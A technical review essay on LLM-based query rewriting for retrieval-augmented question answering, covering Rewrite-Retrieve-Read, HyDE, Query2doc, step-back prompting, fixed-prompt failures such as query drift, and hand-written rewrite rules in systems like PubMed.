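| ChatGPT, prompted rewriter | 77.0% | 63.5% | 72.6% | 76.4% |
| Vicuna-13B, no search | 39.8% | 34.9% | 50.2% | 46.6% |
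| Vicuna-13B, original question | 40.2% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna-13B, prompted rewriter | 42.0% | 41.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained rewriter | 43.2% | 40.9% | 59.3% | 51.2% |

In their abstract, Ma and colleagues report "consistent performance improvement", but with ChatGPT as the reader, the prompted rewriter scored 1.8 percentage points lower than plain search on social sciences, a difference of about 11 of some 600 questions. Across all four categories, rewriting gave roughly nine more correct answers in about 2,700.

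Vicuna-13B gained more evenly, by 1.6 to 1.9 points in each category. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger reader model already contains more knowledge, so retrieved text helps it less. Training the rewriter raised Vicuna's scores further in two categories and lowered them in the other two.

All of these scores measure correctness. The paper cites hallucination as a reason for the work but never measures it. Some of the extra right answers surely replaced false ones, but exact match can't show how many, because it gives false answers and abstentions the same score.

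One of the paper's multiple-choice examples shows that retrieved evidence can be only loosely related to the answer. The question was what would most concern community planners before a car factory is built, and the correct option was its effect on the environment. The rewritten query left out the options and returned mostly introductions to community planning. These contained the word "environment" several times, and the reader chose the correct option. Ma and colleagues mark the search as a hit, though a page can mention the environment often without saying what planners care about most.

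### Better searches, few extra answers

For AmbigNQ, Ma and colleagues also checked how often the retrieved text contained the reference answer.

| Query | Text kept | Hit ratio | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Bing snippets | 61.1% | 38.7% |
| Prompted rewriter | Bing snippets | 63.5% | 39.8% |
| Original question | Best paragraphs by BM25 | 76.4% | 45.8% |
| Prompted rewriter | Best paragraphs by BM25 | 77.5% | 46.4% |
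| Trained rewriter | Best paragraphs by BM25 | 82.2% | 47.8% |

With the trained rewriter, the retrieved text contained the answer for 58 more questions per 1,000 than with the original question (a 5.8-point rise in hit ratio), but the reader answered only 20 more correctly (a 2.0-point rise in exact match).

The reader was the bottleneck. ChatGPT's exact match was only 58.4% even when the text retrieved with the original question contained the answer. If the other questions were no harder, a rewriter that made every search succeed would bring the overall score to about 58%. Part of the shortfall is due to wording, since F1 on the same questions was 69.5%, and some passages probably contained the answer by coincidence. The reader can also base its answer on a misleading passage when a good one is beside it.

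These numbers also give a rough idea of how much the better searches should have helped. If the 58.4% comes from the BM25 searches, ChatGPT must have been right on only about 5% of the questions where the text lacked the answer, because 0.764 × 58.4 + 0.236 × 5 is about 45.8. Finding text with the answer for another 5.8% of the questions should then add about three points, and the actual gain was two. The difference is small enough to be chance. But training rewarded T5 directly for finding text that contained the answer, so it may also have learned to find pages that mention the right words without answering the question.

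Searching with the original question but using the best paragraphs instead of snippets raised exact match by 7.1 points, over three times what the trained rewriter added. With snippets, both the original question and the prompted rewrite scored below the 42.1% achieved without search.

The trained rewriter seems to help more when the search is poorer. With snippets alone, its queries had a hit ratio of 73.4%, 12.3 points above that of the original question. Ma and colleagues do not report exact match scores for that setting.

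### Choosing not to search

A rewriter can also output "None", in which case the system skips the search and the reader answers from memory. This can prevent errors, because a search sometimes turns a right answer into a wrong one. The option matters most on PopQA, whose creators were studying when retrieval improves answers and when it makes them worse.

To test these decisions, Ma and colleagues compared the questions that got "None" with the questions ChatGPT could answer unaided. They measured the overlap with F1, which here combines the share of skipped searches that were unnecessary with the share of unnecessary searches that were skipped. The prompted rewriter scored 71.9% and the trained one 67.1%. Always skipping the search would score about 59% on PopQA, so both rewriters could tell to some extent which questions needed a search.

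They also tried a narrower target, the questions that ChatGPT got right unaided but wrong after a search. The scores were closer, at 78.7% for the prompted rewriter and 77.4% for the trained one.

The prompted rewriter had an advantage here because ChatGPT both rewrote the questions and answered them. A model that can answer a question is also fairly well placed to judge that it doesn't need a search, whereas T5 had to learn from rewards which questions a different model could answer. The reward formula may have made this harder. If it applies as written when no text is retrieved, Hit is −1, and a correct answer gets a reward of 1 without a search but 3 after a successful one. This would have encouraged T5 to search even when ChatGPT could already answer the question.

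### Later tests of the pipeline

Other researchers have since rebuilt the trained version as a baseline for their own methods, which gives some idea of how well the gains hold up. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it with Llama-3-8B, an open model, and searched Wikipedia. The rewriter raised exact match over a similar system without one, from 32.3% to 33.9% on HotpotQA, from 38.3% to 39.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 30.7% to 31.9% on AmbigQA.

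On HotpotQA and AmbigQA, these gains are about half the size of those Ma and colleagues found on HotpotQA and AmbigNQ. They also look small next to the gain Chen and colleagues got by training the reader. Before that training, Llama-3-8B scored 20.6% on HotpotQA with retrieved text, slightly below the 21.3% it scored with no search. Training it to answer from such text raised the score to 32.3%. This fits the AmbigNQ results, in which the reader failed to use much of what the search had found.

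The trained T5 rewriter did worse in *DMQR-RAG* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024), which used Bing for the search and GPT-4 as the reader. On HotpotQA, it raised F1 from 47.8% with the original question to 48.1%. On FreshQA, a set of questions that require up-to-date knowledge, it lowered accuracy from 69.0% to 66.5%. The search results also got worse, as the share of questions with a relevant document in the top five fell from 71.5% to 65.7%.

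Li and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a general rewriting prompt. GPT-4 beat the trained T5 on FreshQA (70.8% accuracy) and AmbigNQ (51.2% exact match against 49.3%), but lost by one point on HotpotQA. So a much larger model with a fixed prompt could match or beat a small model trained for the job. Ma and colleagues had warned that training a rewriter for one task makes it harder to move to another. Rewriters can also transfer poorly between search engines. In *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025), some rewriters trained for one retriever produced queries that did far worse than the original question on a different retriever.

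The most recent evidence suggests that rewriting helps less when the search system is already good. *Better Together* (Shanian, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested several prompted rewriting methods, though not Ma and colleagues' rewriters, on a modern pipeline in which a second model re-scores the passages that the search finds. The top ten results included a relevant document for 97.1% of HotpotQA questions and 93.7% of AmbigNQ questions when the search used the original question, and for 97.7% and 95.5% with the best rewriting methods. On a harder collection of company documents, the best method raised the figure from 39.2% to 42.9%.

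The HotpotQA and AmbigNQ collections had fewer than 50,000 documents each, so finding the right one was much easier than on the open web. A rewriter that sends several queries also retrieves more documents, which could help whatever the queries say. Shanian and colleagues tested for this effect, which Ma and colleagues had not done. On the company documents, combining four methods gained 12.5 points over the original question, while searching more thoroughly with the original question alone gained about five points, or 40% of that. Ma and colleagues let ChatGPT send several queries where plain search sent one, so part of their prompted rewriter's gain may also come from retrieving more documents.

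### Does "raw prompting" describe it?

Cho and colleagues cite Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, among other works, in their complaint about raw prompting. In the 2026 version of their paper, they also list it among approaches that use a "one-size-fits-all rewrite strategy" and do not learn an adaptive selection policy.

In the prompted version, ChatGPT received the same instruction and examples for every question, and the results of one search did not affect how it rewrote the next question. This version is the easiest to copy. LangChain's *Rewrite-Retrieve-Read*, a template for developers, runs the rewriting step on OpenAI's models and needs only an access key.

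That description fits the trained version poorly. T5 took the whole question as input, could write any query, and learned from whether the reader succeeded. Cho and colleagues' bandit receives only the 17 yes-or-no features derived from the question's words, so it can distinguish at most 131,072 (2^17) kinds of question. T5 did not learn a "selection policy", but only because it had no set of rewrites to select from.

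The bandit is far easier to train than T5, since it only has to learn which of five instructions to use. Its weights also show which features favour which rewrite, while nobody can tell from T5's 770 million parameters why it produced a given rewrite.

One of Cho and colleagues' two broader claims is that fixed rewrites fall short. The results support only a mild form of this claim. A single fixed prompt beat the original question on all three sets of open questions, and the trained rewriter beat that prompt by 1.6 points on HotpotQA and 1.4 on AmbigNQ.

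The other claim is that signals in the question should guide the rewrite. The trained rewriter's success is consistent with this, but T5 may simply have learned a better fixed style. Its queries for the film and the song are both strings of keywords rather than grammatical questions, which may suit Bing and BM25 whatever the question is about. Ma and colleagues did not test whether T5 treats different kinds of question differently. It would have been useful to compare T5 with a single prompt tuned with the same rewards.

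Whether to output "None" as the query is the only decision the paper scored question by question. The prompted rewriter, to which the criticism applies, made this decision better than the trained one.

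## Rewriting with one fixed prompt

The simplest way to rewrite questions is to give an LLM the same instruction every time. Ma and colleagues' prompted rewriter works this way, as do several other methods, most from 2022 and 2023. They differ in what the LLM writes: a clearer question, an invented answer, a broader question or a list of searches.

### Restating the question before answering it

*Rephrase and Respond* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) involves no search. One prompt tells the model to rephrase and expand the question, then answer it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues argue that a question can be clear to people but ambiguous to a model. When asked whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month, GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, and wrongly called August, the eighth month, odd because it has 31 days. Restating the question gives the model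 a chance to settle on the usual meaning before answering.

On ten sets of questions, the prompt raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 65.0% to 89.8%. Six sets of puzzles account for 94% of the gain. For example, accuracy rose from 21.4% to 86.8% on joining the last letters of four names, and from 58.1% to 84.0% on questions about even months, where guessing would score about 50%. On the other four sets, which covered common sense, calendar dates, sports and people's ages, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points.

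Some of the gain may come from the prompt making the model write more before it answers, rather than from the new wording. For example, a question about a birth date is easier to answer once the model has written out the date. Deng and colleagues compared their prompt with "Let's think step by step", which also makes the model write more first, but they did so on two other tasks. On one of these, completing Chinese idioms, GPT-4 got 34 of 105 right with the original question, 33 with the step-by-step prompt and 37 with rephrasing.

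GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B gained less than GPT-4, and both did slightly worse on the sports questions. Vicuna did better when GPT-4 wrote the rewordings, though only by about four or five points on most tasks. Deng and colleagues measured accuracy alone, which can hide a rise in hallucination. When Faghih and colleagues used a similar prompt, GPT-3.5 gave a few more right answers and many more wrong ones.

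### Searching with an invented answer

HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, searches with an invented answer. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, designed it for retrievers that compare vectors. It has three steps:

1. An LLM receives the question and writes one or more passages that answer it, whether or not they are true.
2. An encoder turns the question and each passage into a vector.
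3. The system averages the vectors and retrieves the real documents closest to the average.

If f is the encoder, q the question and d₁ to d_N the invented passages, the search vector is

v = [f(q) + f(d₁) + … + f(d_N)] / (N + 1)

A question rarely resembles the page that answers it, but an invented answer shares much of that page's vocabulary and style. Invented answers will contain some false details, but Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to lose most of these when it compresses the text. The reader model receives only the real documents, so it can't copy a false statement directly from an invented answer.

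HyDE's usual measure is nDCG@10, which scores the top ten search results from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top. If only one document is relevant, the score is 100 when it ranks first, 63 when second, 50 when third and 0 when it is outside the top ten.

On TREC DL 2019, a small set of web searches with human relevance judgments, HyDE raised the score of the retriever Contriever from 44.5 to 61.3. Contriever had not been trained on questions paired with relevant documents. A version trained on many such pairs scored 62.1, so the prompt nearly made up for the missing data. On the 2020 edition, HyDE was further behind, at 57.9 against 63.2.

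*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) also has a model invent a passage, but adds it to the question. It gives GPT-3 four examples and the instruction "Write a passage that answers the given query". For BM25, which matches words, it repeats the question five times so that the longer passage does not outweigh it. Adding the passage raised BM25's score on TREC DL 2019 from 51.2 to 66.2. The passage alone scored 48.7, lower than the question alone, so the user's own words still helped.

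Other prompts in this family have the LLM generate a list of keywords instead of a passage. Some of the prompts in *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* (2023) also include the top three documents from a first search, which give the LLM examples of the collection's vocabulary.

### Broader questions and multiple searches

In step-back prompting, the model begins by asking a more general question than the one it was given. *Take a Step Back* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of which school Estella Leopold attended between August and November 1954. Few pages would mention those months, but a page may well list all her schools, so the model first asks about her education history and then uses what it finds to answer the original question.

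The main test was TimeQA, a set of questions about facts that change over time. Google's PaLM-2L answered 41.5% correctly without retrieval, 57.4% with ordinary retrieval and 68.7% with retrieval and step-back questions combined. Step-back questions helped most on the harder questions, where accuracy was 40.4% without retrieval, 46.8% with ordinary retrieval and 62.3% with step-back questions added.

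For physics exam questions, the model "stepped back" by first stating the relevant principles. This changed 20.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 11.9% from right to wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't say what these are percentages of, but they are probably shares of all the questions, because the difference between them is close to the overall gain of 6.8 points. If so, the prompt helped on average but still spoiled the answers to about one question in eight.

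Decomposition splits a question into parts, as Ma and colleagues' prompt did with the film question. It can help when no single page contains the whole answer, and their prompt did slightly better than plain search on HotpotQA. But the LLM writes all the searches before it sees any results, so it can't use what the first search finds to word the second.

Multi-query rewriting sends several versions of the same question, in the hope that at least one will match the wording of a useful document. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), a system that supports fluid-simulation software, searches with the original question and three rewordings. It then merges the four ranked lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document d the score

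score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

where the sum runs over the lists that contain the document. The constant 60 is the industry standard, according to *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026).

A document ranked first in one list and missing from the others scores 1/61, or 0.016, while a document ranked tenth in two lists scores 2/70, or 0.029. With ten documents per list, any document that appears in two lists therefore ranks above any document that appears in only one. This limits the damage from a single bad rewording. But if two or three rewordings share a mistake, the wrong documents they all retrieve will rank above any document that only the original question retrieves.

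Part of any gain may also come simply from retrieving more documents, as Shanian and colleagues' tests suggest.

### The same prompt on two questions

*Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) shows that the same prompt can improve one question and harm another. For every search, Kotte gave Ministral 8B, a small open model, the same instruction to keep the intent, improve clarity and add relevant context.

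| | Medical question | Financial question |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Which biomarkers predict the severe clinical course of 2019-nCOV infection?" | "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" |
| Rewrite | The same, with "COVID-19" in place of "2019-nCOV" | "How can I rollover stock into my Roth IRA?" |
| nDCG@10 | 32 → 87 | 100 → 0 |

The name "2019-nCoV" dates from the start of the pandemic, and most documents in the medical collection use "COVID-19", so the rewrite brought the question's wording closer to theirs. The relevant financial document uses only the word "transfer", which the rewrite removed from the question. That rewrite also changed the question's meaning by replacing "Is it possible" with "How can I", which assumes that the answer is yes.

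In both cases the model replaced a term with one that seemed at least as good. The effect of each swap depended on the documents, so the questions alone don't show that the first would help and the second would hurt.

Kotte ran the prompt on three collections with four versions of two retrievers. Scores fell by an average of 9.0% on 648 financial questions, rose by 5.1% on 50 medical ones and barely changed on 300 scientific claims. The medical gain is uncertain because it rests on so few questions. Within each collection, the prompt improved results for some queries and worsened them for others. With one of the retrievers, it improved results for 122 financial questions and worsened them for 225, and improved results for 30 medical questions and worsened them for 16.

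To explain the difference, Kotte compared how common each new term was in the collection with how common the old one had been. For medical questions that improved, the new terms were a median of 2.5 times as common, against 2.0 times for those that got worse and 2.8 times for those whose scores did not change. The averages were much further apart, at 1,153 times for questions that improved and 2.7 times for those that got worse, because a few extreme swaps raised the first figure. Moving towards the collection's vocabulary is therefore a rather poor explanation for the typical question, although it explains the COVID-19 example well.

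Kotte also trained a program to predict which rewrites would do harm and use the original question in those cases. Its inputs were how much each rewrite changed the question's length and words, and how well the new wording matched the relevant documents. The second input would not be available in a real system. The table shows the average score across the three collections.

| Policy | Average nDCG@10 |
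|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 55.6 |
| Always rewrite | 55.4 |
| Let the program decide | 56.3 |
| Rewrite only the medical questions | 57.2 |
| Choose the better version of each question, with the results known | 60.4 |

The results support Cho and colleagues' first claim, that fixed rewrites fall short. Always rewriting was no better than never rewriting, and choosing perfectly for each question would have gained about five points. Their second claim has less support, because the program's gain over never rewriting was not statistically significant. A crude rule based on the collection did better than predicting question by question, although Kotte chose that rule after seeing the results. The program used only three features, so it might do better with richer signals.

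### Additions that change the request

The instruction to keep the user's intent did not prevent query drift. One financial search in Kotte's test was "Tax: 1099 paper form". The rewriter turned it into a search for instructions on Form 1099-NEC, one variety of the 1099, and the score fell from 63 to 0. Another user asked a personal finance question about how "taking over payments" works. The rewriter added "in e-commerce platforms", and the score fell from 83 to 0.

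Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, found the same fault when they examined 30 cases where adding generated text had made a search worse. In two cases, the supposedly wrong document was relevant. In the other 28, the added text had either diluted the original request or contained keywords that made an irrelevant document look relevant. For example, the expansion of a question about using bitcoins as collateral for a loan added "Home Equity Line of Credit", and a document containing that phrase ranked above the right one.

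A stricter prompt prevents some of this harm. When Kotte told the rewriter to keep all technical terms and add no new constraints, the share of financial questions that got worse fell from 35.3% to 23.6%. When the rewriter was told to expand freely, the share was 42.4%. But a cautious prompt may also help fewer questions, so less harm doesn't guarantee a higher average.

### Invented facts and unfamiliar subjects

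An LLM that writes an answer to use as a search query can get the facts wrong. One test query for Query2doc was about who sings the theme song of the television series *Monk*. The LLM named the right song and singer, but wrote that the series had used the song since its premiere in 2002. The song actually became the theme in the second season, in 2003. This mistake would do little harm to a search for the singer, but if the user had wanted the date, the system would have searched for the wrong year.

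Invented answers may therefore work best when the LLM already knows the material that the search is supposed to find. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) call this "knowledge leakage" in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, and tested for it on three sets of claims that a system has to check against evidence. For each claim, another LLM checked whether the passage written for HyDE or Query2doc contained a sentence that followed from the correct evidence. It found such a sentence for between 28% and 84% of the claims, depending on the model, method and dataset.

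On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, searching with the claim itself found 26.8% of the relevant documents in the top five results. HyDE, which searches with a passage written by a model, found 37.3% when the model was GPT-4o-mini. HyDE found 40.0% when the passage contained a sentence that matched the evidence, and only 23.4% when the passage did not. Yoon and colleagues saw the same pattern in almost all their tests, and concluded that the methods were effective, on average, only when the model had reproduced the evidence.

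This conclusion is slightly too strong. The 26.8% is an average over all claims, and the claims for which the model had no matching knowledge may have been harder to search for even without HyDE. HyDE could have helped on those claims and still scored below 26.8%. Yoon and colleagues also caution that they haven't shown that training on the evidence caused the gains.

In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem. They asked an LLM each question directly, grouped the questions by whether it had answered correctly, and gave each group its own baseline. The table shows BM25's nDCG@10 on MS MARCO, a set of web searches, with GPT-3.5 as the rewriter.

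| | GPT-3.5 could not answer | GPT-3.5 could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 24.76 | 22.01 |
| Keywords added | −0.87 | +2.59 |
| Answer passage added | −0.55 | +5.20 |
| Paraphrase | +0.07 | +1.81 |

The answer passage helped most when GPT-3.5 knew the answer and hurt slightly when it didn't. Paraphrasing helped less but was safer, probably because a model can reword a question without knowing the answer. In a similar test, answer passages hurt only "what" and "who" questions. Passages written for these questions tend to contain names, and retrievers weight names heavily, so a wrong name can bring up the wrong documents. Expansion helped with "how" questions even when the model could not answer them.

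Rewriting can still improve retrieval on unfamiliar questions. On Natural Questions, adding a passage written by Llama 3 8B raised BM25's score by 7.4 points on questions the model got wrong and by 9.4 points on those it got right. A model may know enough about a subject to write useful search terms even if it gets the answer wrong. The questions were also sorted by exact match, which will have counted some correct answers as wrong.

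The two studies suggest that invented answers help the search most when the model could have answered without it. The search can still provide a source in those cases, but it adds less protection against false answers when the model couldn't have answered alone, which is when the user needs it most. Better searches may also have little effect on the final result. On FEVER, HyDE raised the share of relevant documents found by 10.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's F1 for judging whether the claims were true rose by only 2.5 points.

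### Choosing one meaning too early

A rewriter that receives "Tell me about Tesla" may write about the carmaker and leave out the inventor. HyDE's averaging doesn't solve this, because if one passage is about the company and another about the inventor, the average of their vectors may not be close to either subject. Gao and colleagues say their method assumes an unambiguous question and leave ambiguous ones for later work.

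Abe and colleagues tested ambiguous questions with AmbigDocs, in which one name refers to several things. They measured recall@100, the share of relevant documents that appear in the first hundred results. With Contriever as the retriever, adding an answer passage to the query cut recall by 17.0 percentage points for names with two or three meanings and by 25.5 points for names with four or more. With BM25, recall rose by 1.8 points in the first group and did not change in the second.

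They also ranked the meanings of each name by views of the matching Wikipedia pages. Expansion mostly helped or did no harm with popular meanings, but worked less well for rarer ones. Only paraphrasing combined with BM25 beat the original question at every level of popularity.

Measuring only the top results can hide how narrow a search has become. For web searches on subjects with four or more subtopics, adding keywords raised BM25's nDCG@10 by 11.3 points but cut its recall@100 by 17.4 points, as the search lost many documents about the other subtopics. The effect was weaker on AmbigQA, where the ambiguity often concerns the date or the kind of answer wanted, and the same documents may be relevant to several interpretations of a question.

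### Retrievers that needed no help

Better retrievers gain less from query rewriting. Weller and colleagues tested 11 ways of expanding questions or documents with 24 retrieval models on 12 datasets. Expansion generally helped weak models and harmed strong ones. The table shows nDCG@10 before and after HyDE, using passages generated by GPT-3.5.

| Retrieval model | Web searches (TREC DL 2019) | Financial questions (FiQA) |
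|---|---|---|
| DPR | 38.4 → 57.2 | 14.4 → 18.0 |
| Contriever, trained on labelled searches | 62.3 → 71.6 | 29.6 → 29.3 |
| MonoT5-3B | 71.7 → 67.7 | 45.9 → 31.2 |

MonoT5-3B is good at telling apart documents on closely related subjects, and extra text in the question obscures those distinctions. The design may have understated the benefits of rewriting, because the models re-ranked only 100 documents that BM25 had already found, so a rewrite could not bring in a document that BM25 had missed. But Weller and colleagues saw the same pattern when they re-ranked up to 10,000 documents.

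Very long queries were a partial exception. On ArguAna, where each query is a whole argument of about 200 words, HyDE raised MonoT5-3B's score by 15.8 points, apparently because the rewrite was shorter and closer to the questions the model had trained on. On another set of long queries, in which people describe something whose name they have forgotten, HyDE lowered the same model's score by 26.8 points.

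Rewriting can still help a modern system. The best methods in Shanian and colleagues' 2026 tests brought small gains to a pipeline that was already finding most of the right documents. But a gain measured on plain BM25 or an untrained retriever is weak evidence of how the same prompt will affect a good retriever.

### The case for a fixed prompt

A fixed prompt needs no training data and works with any retriever, including one that the developer can't modify. It is most useful when nobody has labelled examples for a language or subject. On Japanese questions, for instance, HyDE raised multilingual Contriever's score from 19.5 to 30.7 on a measure of how high the first relevant document ranks.

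A prompt can also partly replace a better retriever. On TREC DL 2019, the trained Contriever scored 71.6 with HyDE, almost the same as MonoT5-3B with the original question. Training is the safer option when examples are available. Kotte trained two retrievers on about 5,000 financial questions and raised their FiQA scores by 1.4% and 4.3%, whereas the rewriting prompt lowered them.

A fixed prompt is easy to set up, but it can slow down searches. In 2023, Query2doc added more than two seconds to each search while it waited for the LLM's reply, and the longer query increased BM25's search time from 16 to 177 milliseconds. *Your Dense Retriever is Secretly an Expeditious Reasoner* (2025) describes a system that saves time by sending only difficult questions to an LLM and approximating the effect of a rewrite for the rest. The system found documents at least as well as one that rewrote every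 question, but it uses more than a single fixed prompt.

The main advantage of fixed prompts is that they can improve whenever the LLM does. BM25 scored 51.2 with the original question. With the same Query2doc prompt, it scored 52.0 when a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote the passages and 69.2 when GPT-4 wrote them. A better LLM can even turn a harmful prompt into a helpful one. HyDE lowered the score of the trained version of Contriever from 62.1 to 60.2 when an 11-billion-parameter model wrote the passages, but raised it to 67.4 when GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, wrote them.

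Part of this improvement probably comes from larger models knowing more of the answers. In Yoon and colleagues' tests of Query2doc on FEVER, Llama 3.1 70B improved the search more than the 8B version did, and the passages it wrote contained the correct evidence more often (78.3% against 68.5%). A better LLM did not remove the harm to strong retrievers in 2023 tests by Weller and colleagues, who reached the same conclusion with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5.

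The leading models of 2026 are far stronger than any of the rewriters in these experiments, including Kotte's, so they should invent fewer facts and recognise more names. They still can't determine from a question alone whether a particular collection uses "transfer" or "rollover". Showing the rewriter documents from the collection can help. On FiQA, HyDE lowered MonoT5-3B's score by 14.7 points, while a method that supplied GPT-3.5 with terms from the top three search results lowered it by 3.8.

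## Hand-written rewrite rules

People wrote rules to reword questions long before language models could do it. Each rule has a condition and a transformation, which the program applies to any question that meets the condition. A rule might expand acronyms from a table, add synonyms from a thesaurus, insert the year into questions about current events, or split a question at the word "and".

Hand-written rules also respond to simple signals in the question, although Cho and colleagues contrast them with rewrites that use its "contextual signals". The condition "if the question contains an acronym", for example, makes the rewrite depend on the wording, as their bandit does. The main difference is that a person decides in advance which change suits which signal, and the program never learns from the results.

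### Three rules on three questions

Suppose a search system applies these rules in order:

1. If the question contains an acronym from a table, replace it with the full name.
2. If the question contains "current" or "latest", add the year at the end.
3. If the question contains "and", split it there into two searches.

| Question | What the system searches for |
|---|---|
| Who is the current president of the ECB? | "Who is the current president of the European Central Bank 2026" |
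| When did NASA launch Voyager 1? | "When did National Aeronautics" and "Space Administration launch Voyager 1" |
| Why does my phone die by lunchtime? | The original question |

The first rewrite works well because an up-to-date page about the bank probably contains both its full name and the year. But it would retrieve the wrong pages for someone asking about the England and Wales Cricket Board, which is also abbreviated ECB.

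Two rules conflict in the second question. The acronym rule adds an "and" that the user never typed, and the splitting rule then breaks the agency's name at that word. Running the splitting rule first would fix this question, but a user who typed the full name would still get two useless searches.

No rule covers the third question. The most helpful pages probably use the word "battery", but a developer would only add a rule linking dying phones to batteries after thinking of the problem or seeing it in the search logs.

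### How PubMed rewrites searches

PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's search engine for medical research, uses a large set of rules called Automatic Term Mapping to compare each search with lists of medical subject headings, journal titles and author names. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *PubMed's Automatic Term Mapping Enhanced* (2004) gives the example of "hay fever", which PubMed turns into a search for records that have either the matching subject heading or the same words in their text.

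PubMed checks a phrase against its lists in a fixed order and stops at the first match, according to *Automatic Term Mapping*, an archived tutorial. It therefore treats a phrase that is both a subject heading and a journal title as a subject heading. If no list contains the phrase, PubMed breaks it apart and tries again.

Even a system this large has gaps. The National Library of Medicine's *Using PubMed in Evidence-Based Practice* includes an exercise on the effects of probiotics on "gut health". PubMed has a heading that matches "health" but none for "gut" or "gut health", so students have to try alternatives such as "gastrointestinal microbiome" themselves.

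Rules can also broaden a search too much. *PubMed Mapping Tester*, a web tool that displays these translations, shows that a search for "covid-19" also covers COVID-19 vaccines, testing and serotherapy. Someone looking for the disease's symptoms may have to sort through papers on vaccines.

Users can see how PubMed rewrote their search and work around a translation they dislike. The National Library of Medicine's *Module 2* explains how to check the full search, with the example of "emergency room" becoming "emergency service, hospital". NYU's *PubMed* guide warns that the mapping sometimes adds irrelevant terms and can make searches harder to reproduce, and suggests turning it off for more precise results.

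### Thesaurus expansion and query drift

According to *Automatic Query Expansion in Information Retrieval* (Carpineto and Romano, 2012), Maron and Kuhns suggested adding words to searches automatically as early as 1960. Researchers were studying the query drift this can cause decades before they used LLMs to rewrite queries.

Adding words from a thesaurus can easily make a query drift off topic because many words have several meanings. WordNet, a hand-compiled database of English, lists six senses of the noun "swing", including a golf stroke and a playground toy. A program that picks the wrong sense could add "putt" and "chip" to a search about playgrounds.

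In the early 1990s, Voorhees avoided this problem in *On Expanding Query Vectors with Lexically Related Words* by choosing the word senses by hand. A program then added synonyms and closely related words from WordNet, giving them half the weight of the original words. Voorhees considered the results an upper bound on what a fully automatic version could achieve.

Even so, the expansion made almost no difference. It added an average of 12.8 terms to each of 50 search topics. Average precision, which rewards ranking relevant documents near the top, went from 0.3408 to 0.3397. The first 100 results contained 46.9 relevant documents on average with or without the extra words. Giving the added words more weight or including more distantly related words affected individual searches more, but made results worse overall.

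One topic was investment in biotechnology. WordNet had no entry for "biotechnology", so Voorhees chose entries for investment, capital, biomedical science and genes. The number of relevant documents in the first 100 fell from 52 to 33. All the added words were related to the topic, but together they put too much emphasis on money. In a search about deaths caused by weather, adding synonyms for "death" brought in too many articles about deaths from other causes.

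Voorhees thought WordNet expansion most likely brought no improvement because the topic descriptions were already long and detailed. In another of her experiments, it did help with short, incomplete queries, which are closer to what people type into a search box. Other kinds of expansion were also more successful. Lu and Keefer, in *Query Expansion/Reduction and its Impact on Retrieval Effectiveness*, wrote that studies using the same series of test collections generally found a benefit.

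Voorhees also suspected that the most useful links between words are "specific and idiosyncratic", and that another general thesaurus would therefore do no better than WordNet. She thought so partly because relevance feedback had succeeded, in which the system takes new search terms from documents the user marked as relevant.

An online textbook from the Stanford NLP Group calls thesaurus expansion a "global" method because it does not depend on the query's results, and relevance feedback a "local" method because it does. Search researchers had local methods by 1971, so using a contextual signal to guide a rewrite is an old idea, although the signal came from the documents rather than the question's grammar.

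### The evidence that rules are widely used

Cho and colleagues write that "manual, rule-based rewriting is widely used" and cite three works from 2024, but none of them uses hand-written rules to reword people's questions.

Liu and Mozafari (2024), in *Query Rewriting via Large Language Models*, rewrite queries in SQL, a language for requesting information from databases. They aim to get exactly the same result faster, so the work has little to do with preventing false answers. But they say that rules are the most common approach to automated SQL rewriting, which supports Cho and colleagues' claim as it applies to databases.

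But Liu and Mozafari built their own system, GenRewrite, to overcome the limits of such rules. GenRewrite asks an LLM to rewrite a query and describe the change in plain English, for example "Remove unnecessary UNION ALL operation". (UNION ALL stacks tables together, which wastes time if the query later separates them again.) When a new query arrives, GenRewrite finds similar past queries and suggests rules that worked on them. It scores each rule r as

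score(r) = benefit(r) × Σ wᵢ

where benefit(r) is the rule's average speedup so far, and the sum runs over the similar queries that used the rule. The weight wᵢ is larger for closer matches, and the weights of all the similar queries add up to 1. Suppose there are two similar queries with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A rule that worked only on the closer one, with an average speedup of 4, scores 3. A rule that worked only on the other, with an average speedup of 8, scores 2, so GenRewrite ranks the first rule higher.

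This helped with a query called Q4. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 failed in ten attempts to suggest removing UNION ALL, but GenRewrite had learned the rule from a similar query and made Q4 run 5.7 times as fast. GenRewrite chooses rewrites based on the query and past rewards, so it is closer to what Cho and colleagues propose than to the static approach they criticize.

The second work, *RaFe* (Mao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), does reword questions for a search engine, but it trains a language model to do so using scores from a program that ranks documents. Its baselines include two fixed prompts but no hand-written rules.

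The third paper, *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2024), improves the instructions for LLM agents that carry out tasks such as moving boxes around a grid. People wrote rules that turn common failures into feedback. For instance, if an agent keeps repeating the same action, a rule produces a message that the agent is stuck in a loop. Another LLM uses the feedback to write better instructions for the whole task. The hand-written rules comment on an agent's mistakes rather than rewriting users' questions.

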